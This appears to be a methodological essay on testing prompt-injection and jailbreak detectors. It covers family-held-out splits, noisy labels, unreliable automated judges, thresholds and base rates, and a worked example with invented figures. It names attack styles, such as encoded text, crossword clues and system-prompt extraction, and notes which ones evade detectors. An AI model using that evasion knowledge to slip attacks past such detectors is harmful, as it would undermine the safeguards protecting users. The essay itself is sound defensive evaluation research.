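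A held-out score can also be too high because researchers used it to choose settings. For some of the language models, Fomin chose which layer to read based on accuracy on the left-out datasets. On the Llama model, average accuracy on those datasets ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on the layer and position in the text, so picking a favourable setting could raise the score considerably. The published gaps between cross-validation and LODO may therefore be slightly too small for the models where Fomin chose the layer this way.

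No fixed test set, however well someone splits it, can measure how a defence holds up against an attacker who adapts to it.

### When it is too low

Some family-held-out tests are harder than real use, most clearly when researchers build them from families they already know to be difficult. Patel and colleagues did this with malware, and the loss depended mainly on the difficulty they had chosen.

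A tester may also withhold data that any real developer would have. Akhi's 18.2% recall on encoded attacks is a fair estimate for a developer who has never seen such attacks, but few developers are still in that position. Protect AI's detector, which probably trained on encoded attacks, caught all of them. Akhi's figure is still useful as a warning about the next unfamiliar type of attack, but it doesn't estimate the share of encoded attacks that a current product would catch.

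Withholding a family also makes the training data less varied. Zaro's detectors trained on five attack families in each round, while a deployed version would train on all six and probably many more. The fewer families there are, the more withholding one could weaken the detector.

One odd family can distort the average. Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points between cross-validation and LODO over five of the six datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. Adding the sixth, BIPIA, raised the average to 41.1 points. BIPIA supplies over a third of the prompts in this group, so it strongly influences an average weighted by size.

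However, the 41.1-point average gap can't describe Fomin's main detector. That detector classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly when BIPIA was missing from its training data, so its gap there was at most 37 points. Its gaps on the other five datasets were smaller, so its average gap must be below 37. The 41.1 figure presumably comes from a different version of the experiment. With the main detector's results, adding BIPIA would raise the average gap to about 21 points at most, which is still a large change for one dataset to cause.

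The withheld families may also differ from the old ones in a way that real new attacks do not. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reviews 20 years of documented attacks that exploited software flaws unknown to defenders, and concludes that the novelty usually lay in the flaw rather than in the attackers' behaviour. A test that withholds a whole kind of behaviour may therefore underestimate detectors that look for familiar behaviour. But it could also fail to test the real difficulty of noticing that someone has used an unknown flaw, and the paper warns that relying on behaviour alone may overstate how well detectors handle such attacks.

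### Noisy labels and too few families

To withhold a family, a tester must know which examples belong to it. Researchers usually get malware family names by combining the answers of many antivirus engines. *MOTIF* (2021), which introduced the Windows collection that Larson and Leach later used, compared names chosen this way with those in published expert reports. A majority vote of the engines gave the right family in 1,178 cases and the wrong one in 719, an accuracy of 62.1%. Another 1,198 cases had no clear majority.

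Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AndroTruth*, found similar trouble with newer tools. They collected 8,172 malicious Android apps from 187 families and took the family names from expert reports. Two widely used labelling tools agreed with each other but not with the experts on 25.4% of the apps that both tools had named. The tools' agreement is weak evidence that a name is right, since both rely on the same antivirus engines. Experts can disagree as well. Kaspersky and IBM gave one app unrelated names, and the researchers left it out because they couldn't tell which was right.

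Wrong names do less damage to a split than these figures suggest, because a family stays together if a tool gives all its members the same wrong name. Errors are serious when they divide a family or merge two. If some members of a withheld family carry another name, they stay in the training data and the score will probably be too high. In a family of 1,000 samples, an error rate of 2.4% would leave 24 in training, and 24 examples were enough to raise the accuracy of Akhi's prompt detector by 30 points. If two families share a name, withholding one also withholds the other, which may make the test harder than intended.

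Family labels also change over time. Bai and colleagues cite a finding that rescanning the Drebin collection changed about 19% of its family names, so a tester who repeats an old family split with new labels may get different groups.

Even perfect labels don't help much if there are only a few families. Akhi's three withheld types had recalls of 18.2%, 88.1% and 75.0%, which average 60% if each type counts equally. If we treat the three as a random sample of possible types, the usual 95% margin of error for that average is about 92 points either way, which makes the interval wider than the scale from 0% to 100%.

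Repeating the experiment with different random seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Zaro ran everything five times, which shows how much the results vary with the sampling and training, but every run used the same six families. Each test also had 5,000 examples of denial-of-service attacks and only 32 of attacks on websites, yet the two families counted equally in the average.

A long list of families can be misleading too. In *AndroTruth*, the ten largest families contain 52% of the samples, and 91 of the 187 families have fewer than ten samples each. An average over samples mostly describes the big families, while an average over families gives a lot of weight to families too small to measure well.

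### Can the judge tell whether an attack succeeded?

Researchers testing a whole system have to decide whether each attack worked. They usually use a judge, a language model that reads the system's answer and classifies it as harmful or not. If the judge makes more mistakes on unfamiliar attacks, its errors can look like a strength or weakness of the defence.

Let $s$ be the true success rate of the attacks, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured success rate is

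$$s_{\text{measured}} = s\,t + (1-s)\,f.$$

Suppose 5% of attacks succeed in a familiar family and in a withheld one, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers in each. If it also wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers to the familiar attacks and 20% of harmless answers to the withheld ones, the measured success rates are 6.4% and 23.5%. The defence looks much worse on the new family, although it did equally well on both. A judge that misses harmful answers in an unusual style would make the defence look better than it is.

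*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that differences this large are realistic. The researchers attacked four language models with 100 harmful requests, either directly or through one of four attack methods. People then rated 6,642 of the answers on a scale from refusal to full compliance. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful.

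The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their average accuracy was in the mid-50s. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of one model's answers to direct requests and 58% of another's. Changing the threshold helped little. For one judge on one model, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack. A vote among judges was also unreliable, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed and were consistently wrong.

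These errors favour attacks that make many attempts. The Best-of-N attack tries random variations of a request, up to 10,000 times in this study, and counts as successful if the judge flags even one answer. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for these false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

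The near-chance accuracy applies to hard cases, though. People rated only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the sample left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and the study can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. Unfamiliar attacks also aren't the only cause of the errors, since answers to direct requests were among the hardest to judge for one of the models.

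Other studies give a more mixed picture. In a small comparison, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the HarmBench judge agreed with people 82% of the time and another judge agreed 69% of the time. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that switching between two newer judges changed the measured attack success rate by about 30% on each of two language models. That difference could easily be larger than the effect of withholding a family, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers isn't enough to justify using it on a new kind of attack.

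## How should a robustness test be built?

Many misleading scores come from decisions that testers made after generating their data, or never wrote down. A developer can avoid most of these problems by making the decisions in a fixed order, before seeing any test results. Researchers have used most of the steps below separately, but the full sequence is a proposal, and nobody seems to have checked whether its scores predict later performance better than those from a simpler test.

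### State the claim and record where each example came from

A robustness test needs a specific claim, because the claim determines which data to withhold. "The detector is robust" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, at a threshold that flags at most 1% of ordinary messages, the detector catches at least 80% of attacks from families missing from its training data. To test this, the tester would withhold whole attack families from training, and the detector would fail if it caught fewer than 80% of their attacks at that threshold.

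Robustness to attackers who adapt needs a separate test. As Fomin warns, a detector could do almost as well on new datasets as on familiar ones and still be vulnerable to such attackers.

For every attack, the developer should record the generator (with its version and settings), template, seed request, family and date. The seed request is what the attacker wants, such as the ending of a particular novel. For harmless inputs, she should record the source, format and date. She should also write down her rule for what counts as a family. These details are easy to record while she is producing the data but hard to reconstruct later, because a finished prompt rarely shows which template or seed request it came from.

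A generated attack has at least two dates. If a language model rewrites a March template in December, the idea dates from March and the wording from December. A test on later attacks should select them by the date of the idea, or old ideas will be counted as new. This advice is an inference from problems with Android timestamps, and no study has tested it on prompts.

Shire and Kim publish their split files with checksums, short fingerprints that let other researchers confirm they have the same data. This takes little effort and is worth copying.

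### Divide the ideas first and generate variants afterwards

The developer next assigns whole families, templates and seed requests to training, tuning or the final test. She then runs the generators separately within each part. If she generates first and splits the variants at random, rewordings of the same template will end up in more than one part. She can separate them afterwards only if her records are complete and each variant came from a single seed. The second condition may fail if a language model was given all the templates at once, because it may have blended them.

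*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, follows this rule by making new attack variants only from attacks in the training split, so none derives from a validation or test attack.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, went further. They wanted to detect attempts to make a language model reveal confidential text, such as its hidden instructions. They independently set aside 30% of their 83 attack templates and 30% of their 212 sets of hidden instructions, which allowed them to test all four combinations of familiar and new templates and instructions.

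The table gives the AUC of two detectors on the model Llama-4-Scout. Behavior adds a sentence stating that the model will reveal its instructions, and measures the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence. End20 measures the probability the model assigns to the last 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the input.

| Hidden instructions | Attack templates | End20 | Behavior |
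|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.983 | 0.976 |
| New | Familiar | 0.986 | 0.947 |
| Familiar | New | 0.557 | 0.974 |
| New | New | 0.545 | 0.950 |

End20 was slightly better on familiar templates but barely better than guessing on new ones. The end of an attack prompt probably comes from its template, so End20 may have learned to recognise the templates. End20 beat Behavior on four of the eleven language models in this experiment when everything was familiar, and on none when the templates were new.

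A single test in which everything was new would have shown that End20 fails, but not that the templates were responsible. Templates from the same collections can share a technique, so a new template doesn't necessarily belong to a new family. The developer needs a separate test for new families.

### Remove near-duplicates from what the model receives

Dividing the ideas first doesn't guarantee that the parts are distinct, because two generators can independently produce nearly the same prompt. The developer should compare examples in the form the model receives. Akhi's detector, for instance, reads only the first 256 tokens of a prompt, so two long prompts that differ only after that point are the same input to it. For malware, the right comparison may be between images or lists of features, as Larson and Leach found.

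The similarity threshold for counting two examples as near-duplicates is a judgement, so it helps to report results for a strict and a loose threshold. The search for near-duplicates should also include harmless inputs. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, removed duplicates within and between collections before testing detectors, and found no near-duplicates between the collections.

A test on later traffic is a partial exception. If attackers send the same prompt a thousand times, removing the repeats from the test set would change the mix of attacks that the test is supposed to represent.

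### Use different families for tuning and for the final test

Once a developer has used a withheld attack family to choose a setting, that family is no longer unfamiliar. She therefore needs to tune on some withheld families and save others for the final test. Nayan and colleagues kept each test family out of both the training and validation data.

Research on domain generalisation shows how much the choice of validation data can matter. Work in this field trains a model on several sources of data, called domains, and tests it on another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among them in three ways:

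- by accuracy on validation images pooled from the training domains
- by average accuracy on each training domain when the model had trained only on the others
- by accuracy on validation images from the test domain itself, which a real developer wouldn't have.

The Colored MNIST dataset contains handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain. For this dataset, the table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every domain. The last column gives the best of the nine methods over all seven datasets.

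| Validation data | Ordinary training | IRM | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains, pooled | 52.0% | 51.8% | CORAL, 67.2% |
| Each training domain withheld in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | MMD, 64.7% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | MMD, 69.4% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM looks no better than ordinary training when chosen with pooled validation data, but beats it by almost 12 points when the validation data comes from the test domain. With this change, IRM's rank over all seven datasets rises from eighth of nine to second, and the top method overall changes from CORAL to MMD, both of which are designed to make the model represent every domain similarly.

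The likely reason is that developers choose the settings that do best on the validation data. A model that relies on colour does well on validation images in which colour predicts the label as it did in training. If the validation images come from the test domain instead, that model does badly, so the developer picks settings that make less use of colour. Similarly, a detector that flags quotation marks will look good on any validation set whose attacks all contain them.

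Most differences in average accuracy were small. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report in the 2021 version of their paper that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point under equal conditions. Still, the large effect on Colored MNIST shows the risk of tuning on the attack families used in the final test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also objects that choosing a model on the test domain leaks information about the test.

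### Does tuning on withheld families produce a better detector?

Evidence from other fields doesn't support choosing settings by their results on withheld families, even for a developer who cares about new ones. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy when settings were chosen by pooled validation and 63.8% when they were chosen by withholding each training domain in turn. Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of that gap, so the choice made little difference on most datasets.

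Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested the idea more directly, with 64 combinations of settings for an image classifier. Zaveri kept the 16 combinations with the best results on pooled validation data, then chose the one with the best average accuracy on withheld domains after subtracting a penalty for uneven results. Over 14 new domains, this rule beat pooled validation by 0.1 percentage points (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). It did better on five domains and worse on nine, with differences between −4.3 and +2.7 points.

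Neither study involved attacks, so withheld families might still be more useful than pooled validation for tuning a detector. Until someone tests this, pooled validation is a reasonable default. Either way, the developer can also use the tuning families to see how her detector handles unfamiliar attacks without using up the final families.

The tester should settle on a rule, whichever she prefers, before the final test. Zaveri designed a rule using two datasets and finalized it before training or testing anything on two others.

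Tuning on a single withheld family would be risky. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026), a study of models that classify images from inside the gut, one model ranked eighth on the original dataset but second on an outside one. A ranking that held on one outside dataset didn't necessarily hold on another, so the study recommends reporting rankings on several. By the same reasoning, a robustness test should probably use at least two tuning families, although this is again an inference from another field.

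### Give harmless inputs the same formats

Every part of the data needs harmless inputs in the same formats as its attacks. Otherwise a detector can get a high score by flagging the format, as Akhi's did with encoded text.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a careful way to do this. One of its test cases stops an AI agent just after it has opened a bill in a banking task. The researchers change only the part of the prompt where the attack would go, so a detector can't separate the attack from its harmless twin by recognising the task or the conversation. In the reading club, the twin of a crossword attack might ask for a clue whose answer is the author's name instead of the murderer's.

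The final test also needs harmless inputs from sources that the training data lacks. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, the malware detector Drebin was trained on Google Play apps and had an F1 of 0.78 on Google Play but 0.27 on apps from other markets. The researchers advise reporting each market separately. For prompts, the developer can place attacks in documents from the new source, so that the source doesn't reveal the label.

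### Fix the threshold before the final test

The developer sets the threshold on harmless inputs that resemble real traffic, using none of the final test data. She then keeps it fixed, because adjusting it after seeing the test results would be tuning on the test data.

Biswas applied this rule to three published detectors, choosing for each a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one public collection. With those thresholds fixed, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the collection. Lowering the thresholds slightly would have made little difference, because the detectors had rated the missed attacks, on average, at most 1% likely to be attacks.

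The public collection had only 399 harmless prompts, so each threshold depended on roughly the four highest scores. To estimate a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, a developer needs about 10,000 independent harmless inputs.

She also needs to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, and this depends on how rare attacks are. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

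$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Among 100,000 prompts, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of attacks, with recall still at 90%.

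| Share of prompts that are attacks | Real alarms at a 1% false positive rate | Real alarms at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts corresponds to the top row, where both detectors look excellent. With one attack per 1,000 prompts, perfect recall would raise precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) only from 8% to 9%, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate would raise it to 47%. Kan and colleagues require a realistic share of attacks in the test set. A tester with too few harmless inputs to meet that requirement can instead report recall and the false positive rate, then use the formula to calculate precision for any share of attacks.

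A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks when false alarms are strictly limited. *Beyond AUROC* reports average AUCs of up to 0.96 for detectors that read a language model's internal signals. At a false positive rate of about 1%, none of these detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average across twelve families.

If the test covers a whole system and relies on an automated judge, people should check some of the judge's verdicts in every attack family before the final test. In a small audit for *Beyond AUROC*, only 3 of 40 answers that the HarmBench judge had labeled harmful met a stricter standard of practical harm.

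### Report several scores side by side

No single split can support every claim, so the developer reports results from several. Ideally, the test attacks stay the same across splits and only the training data changes, so that a difference between two scores can't be due to one test having harder attacks.

The evaluator should report the result for each attack family and name the worst one, because the average can be high even when the detector misses almost every attack in one family. For small families, the evaluator should give the number of attacks next to the percentage.

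The 95% interval should reflect the number of families, since variants of one family tend to succeed or fail together (the design effect). One way to calculate it is to resample whole families:

1. From the $k$ families in the test, draw $k$ at random, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Average the recall of the families drawn, counting a family twice if it came up twice.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
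4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Resampling individual prompts would usually give a much narrower interval, but it would measure a different kind of uncertainty. *Beyond AUROC* resamples prompts and cautions that its intervals don't measure how well detectors handle new jailbreak strategies. Resampling families comes closer, but it still assumes that future families will resemble those in the test.

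### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The reading club's chatbot is now popular with other clubs, and its developer has collected a year of attempts to make it reveal the endings of novels. She sorts the attempts into eight families and writes ten templates for each. She has four generators: a program that fills in templates, two language models, and an attack algorithm that alters a prompt until the chatbot reveals an ending. Each generator makes five variants of every template, for a total of 8 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 1,600 attacks. Every family also has harmless messages in the same format.

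For the family-held-out test, she divides the families into four pairs. In each of four rounds, she holds out one pair for the final test, tunes on another, and trains on the other four families. After choosing the settings, she retrains the detector on the six families outside the final pair. She sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of a separate set of harmless messages. Over the four rounds, every family is in the final test once.

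She also withholds generators one at a time, and uses five rounds each for the random and template-held-out splits. Each of the 1,600 attacks is therefore tested once under each of the four splits. These are the results for each family under three of them.

| Family | Random | Template-held-out | Family-held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as the author | 100% | 96% | 88% |
| Bedtime story | 100% | 95% | 84% |
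| One letter at a time | 98% | 90% | 42% |
| Fake message from staff | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Encoded text | 99% | 93% | 15% |
| Another language | 98% | 91% | 70% |
| Crossword clue | 97% | 85% | 31% |
| Sequel to the novel | 100% | 93% | 78% |

For the later-period test, she trains and tunes a detector on material from January to September, then tests it on 400 real attacks from October to December. The finished table looks like this.

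| Test | Average recall | 95% interval | Worst result | False positive rate | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.0% | 98–100% | Crossword clue, 97% | 1.0% | Catches new variants of templates in the training data |
| Template-held-out | 92.5% | 90–95% | Crossword clue, 85% | 1.2% | Catches known families in new templates |
| Family-held-out | 62.5% | 43–80% | Encoded text, 15% | 2.6% | Catches new families from known generators |
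| Source-held-out | 80.0% | 59–92% | Attack algorithm, 48% | 3.9% | Catches known families from new generators |
| Later period | 85.0% | None | Crossword clue, 24% | 1.4% | Caught the attacks of the next three months |

Recall falls by 6.5 points when the templates are new and by another 30 when the families are new. The random split's score of 99% would have hidden both drops. The result would not support a claim that the detector catches at least 80% of attacks from new families. Treating the 1,600 attacks as independent would have given an interval of about 60% to 65%, which is far too narrow for a sample of only eight families.

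The source-held-out average of 80% comes from recalls of 93% on the program, 88% and 91% on the two language models, and 48% on the attack algorithm. The interval in that row is calculated by resampling generators, and it is very rough because there are only four. The detector seems to handle familiar kinds of generator well, but the developer has tested only one attack algorithm and can't say much about others.

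In the last row, 320 of the 400 attacks belong to families from before October, a family overlap of 80%. The detector caught 95% of these. The other 80 attacks came from two families that first appeared in October, crossword clues and sequels, and it caught 45% of them. Overall recall is therefore 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85. Recall fell from 92% in October to 87% in November and 76% in December. The developer should report this decline because an average over the period, such as area under time, would hide it. She gives no interval because she has tested only one later period. Repeating the test with other cut-off dates would show how much the score varies.

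The false positive rate matters as much as recall here. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, the figures in the last row imply that only about 6% of alarms are real. The club could still use the detector to pick messages for a second check, but blocking every flagged message would mostly annoy innocent readers.

### Measure how quickly the detector learns a new family

A detector that misses a new attack family at first may still be useful if training on a few examples is enough to correct this. The developer can measure this with an exposure curve, which shows recall on a withheld family after the detector has trained on 0, 5, 20 and 100 attacks from that family. Akhi ran a similar experiment with 24 added examples. Peng and colleagues found that jailbreak defences tended to improve with more examples of each strategy. They reset the detector's threshold after each fine-tuning to keep the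 refusal rate on harmless requests the same, which makes the recall figures comparable.

The added examples and the test attacks should come from different templates. Otherwise, the curve will partly measure how fast the detector memorises templates. The developer in the example adds crossword attacks from five templates and tests on the 100 attacks from the other five. These numbers are also invented.

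| Crossword attacks added | Recall on crossword attacks | Recall on the six original training families | Harmless crossword questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 94% | 3% |
| 5 | 55% | 94% | 6% |
| 20 | 78% | 93% | 14% |
| 100 | 84% | 91% | 27% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 20 examples. But with 100 examples, the detector also flags more than a quarter of harmless crossword questions, so it has partly learned to flag crosswords. Adding harmless crossword questions to the training data would be an obvious next step. Since a lucky choice of five examples could change the second row a lot, she should repeat that test with several sets of five.

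The column for the original families is there because learning one family can harm detection of others. *Beyond AUROC* tested this by replacing some of MTK's stored examples with ones resembling SAA, the jailbreak method that MTK had almost entirely missed on Llama-3. Recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, another language model, the same change lowered recall on SAA itself and reduced average recall on the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

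### What does this cost, and what can a small team do?

The worked example has 19 rounds of training and testing: five each for the random and template-held-out splits, four each for families and generators, and one for the later period. If the developer tries ten settings in each round and then retrains with the best, she trains 209 detectors, plus at least three for the exposure curve. This is manageable with a simple classifier. Fomin's probes took only minutes per round, but Fomin notes that the computation could be prohibitive for detectors that need intensive fine-tuning.

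A team can avoid most of this work by choosing settings once, on the tuning families, and using them in every split. It would then need to keep the final families fixed, since rotating them would put the tuning families in the test. The team could also run all the splits on a small detector and only the most informative ones on the large detector. Patel and colleagues' malware results suggest that families that are hard for a weak detector tend to be hard for a stronger one, but this may not hold for prompts.

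A team with only three families can't realistically set any aside for tuning. It can train on two families and test on the third, repeating this until it has tested each one. It can use default settings or choose settings on new templates from the two training families, and it should set the threshold on ordinary harmless messages. The team still needs harmless inputs in the held-out family's format, as well as the records of templates and dates. The report should give all three results separately. An interval would mean little, because drawing three families with replacement gives only ten different combinations.

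Such a team would learn more from new ideas than from new variants. It could ask 30 people who haven't seen its templates to write one attack each. If the attacks use 30 different techniques and the detector catches them all, the 95% upper bound on the share of new techniques it would miss is about 10%, compared with 63% for three families. The bound assumes that future attackers will think of the same kinds of attack as these 30 people, so the team should recruit people with varied backgrounds, including some who have attacked language models before.
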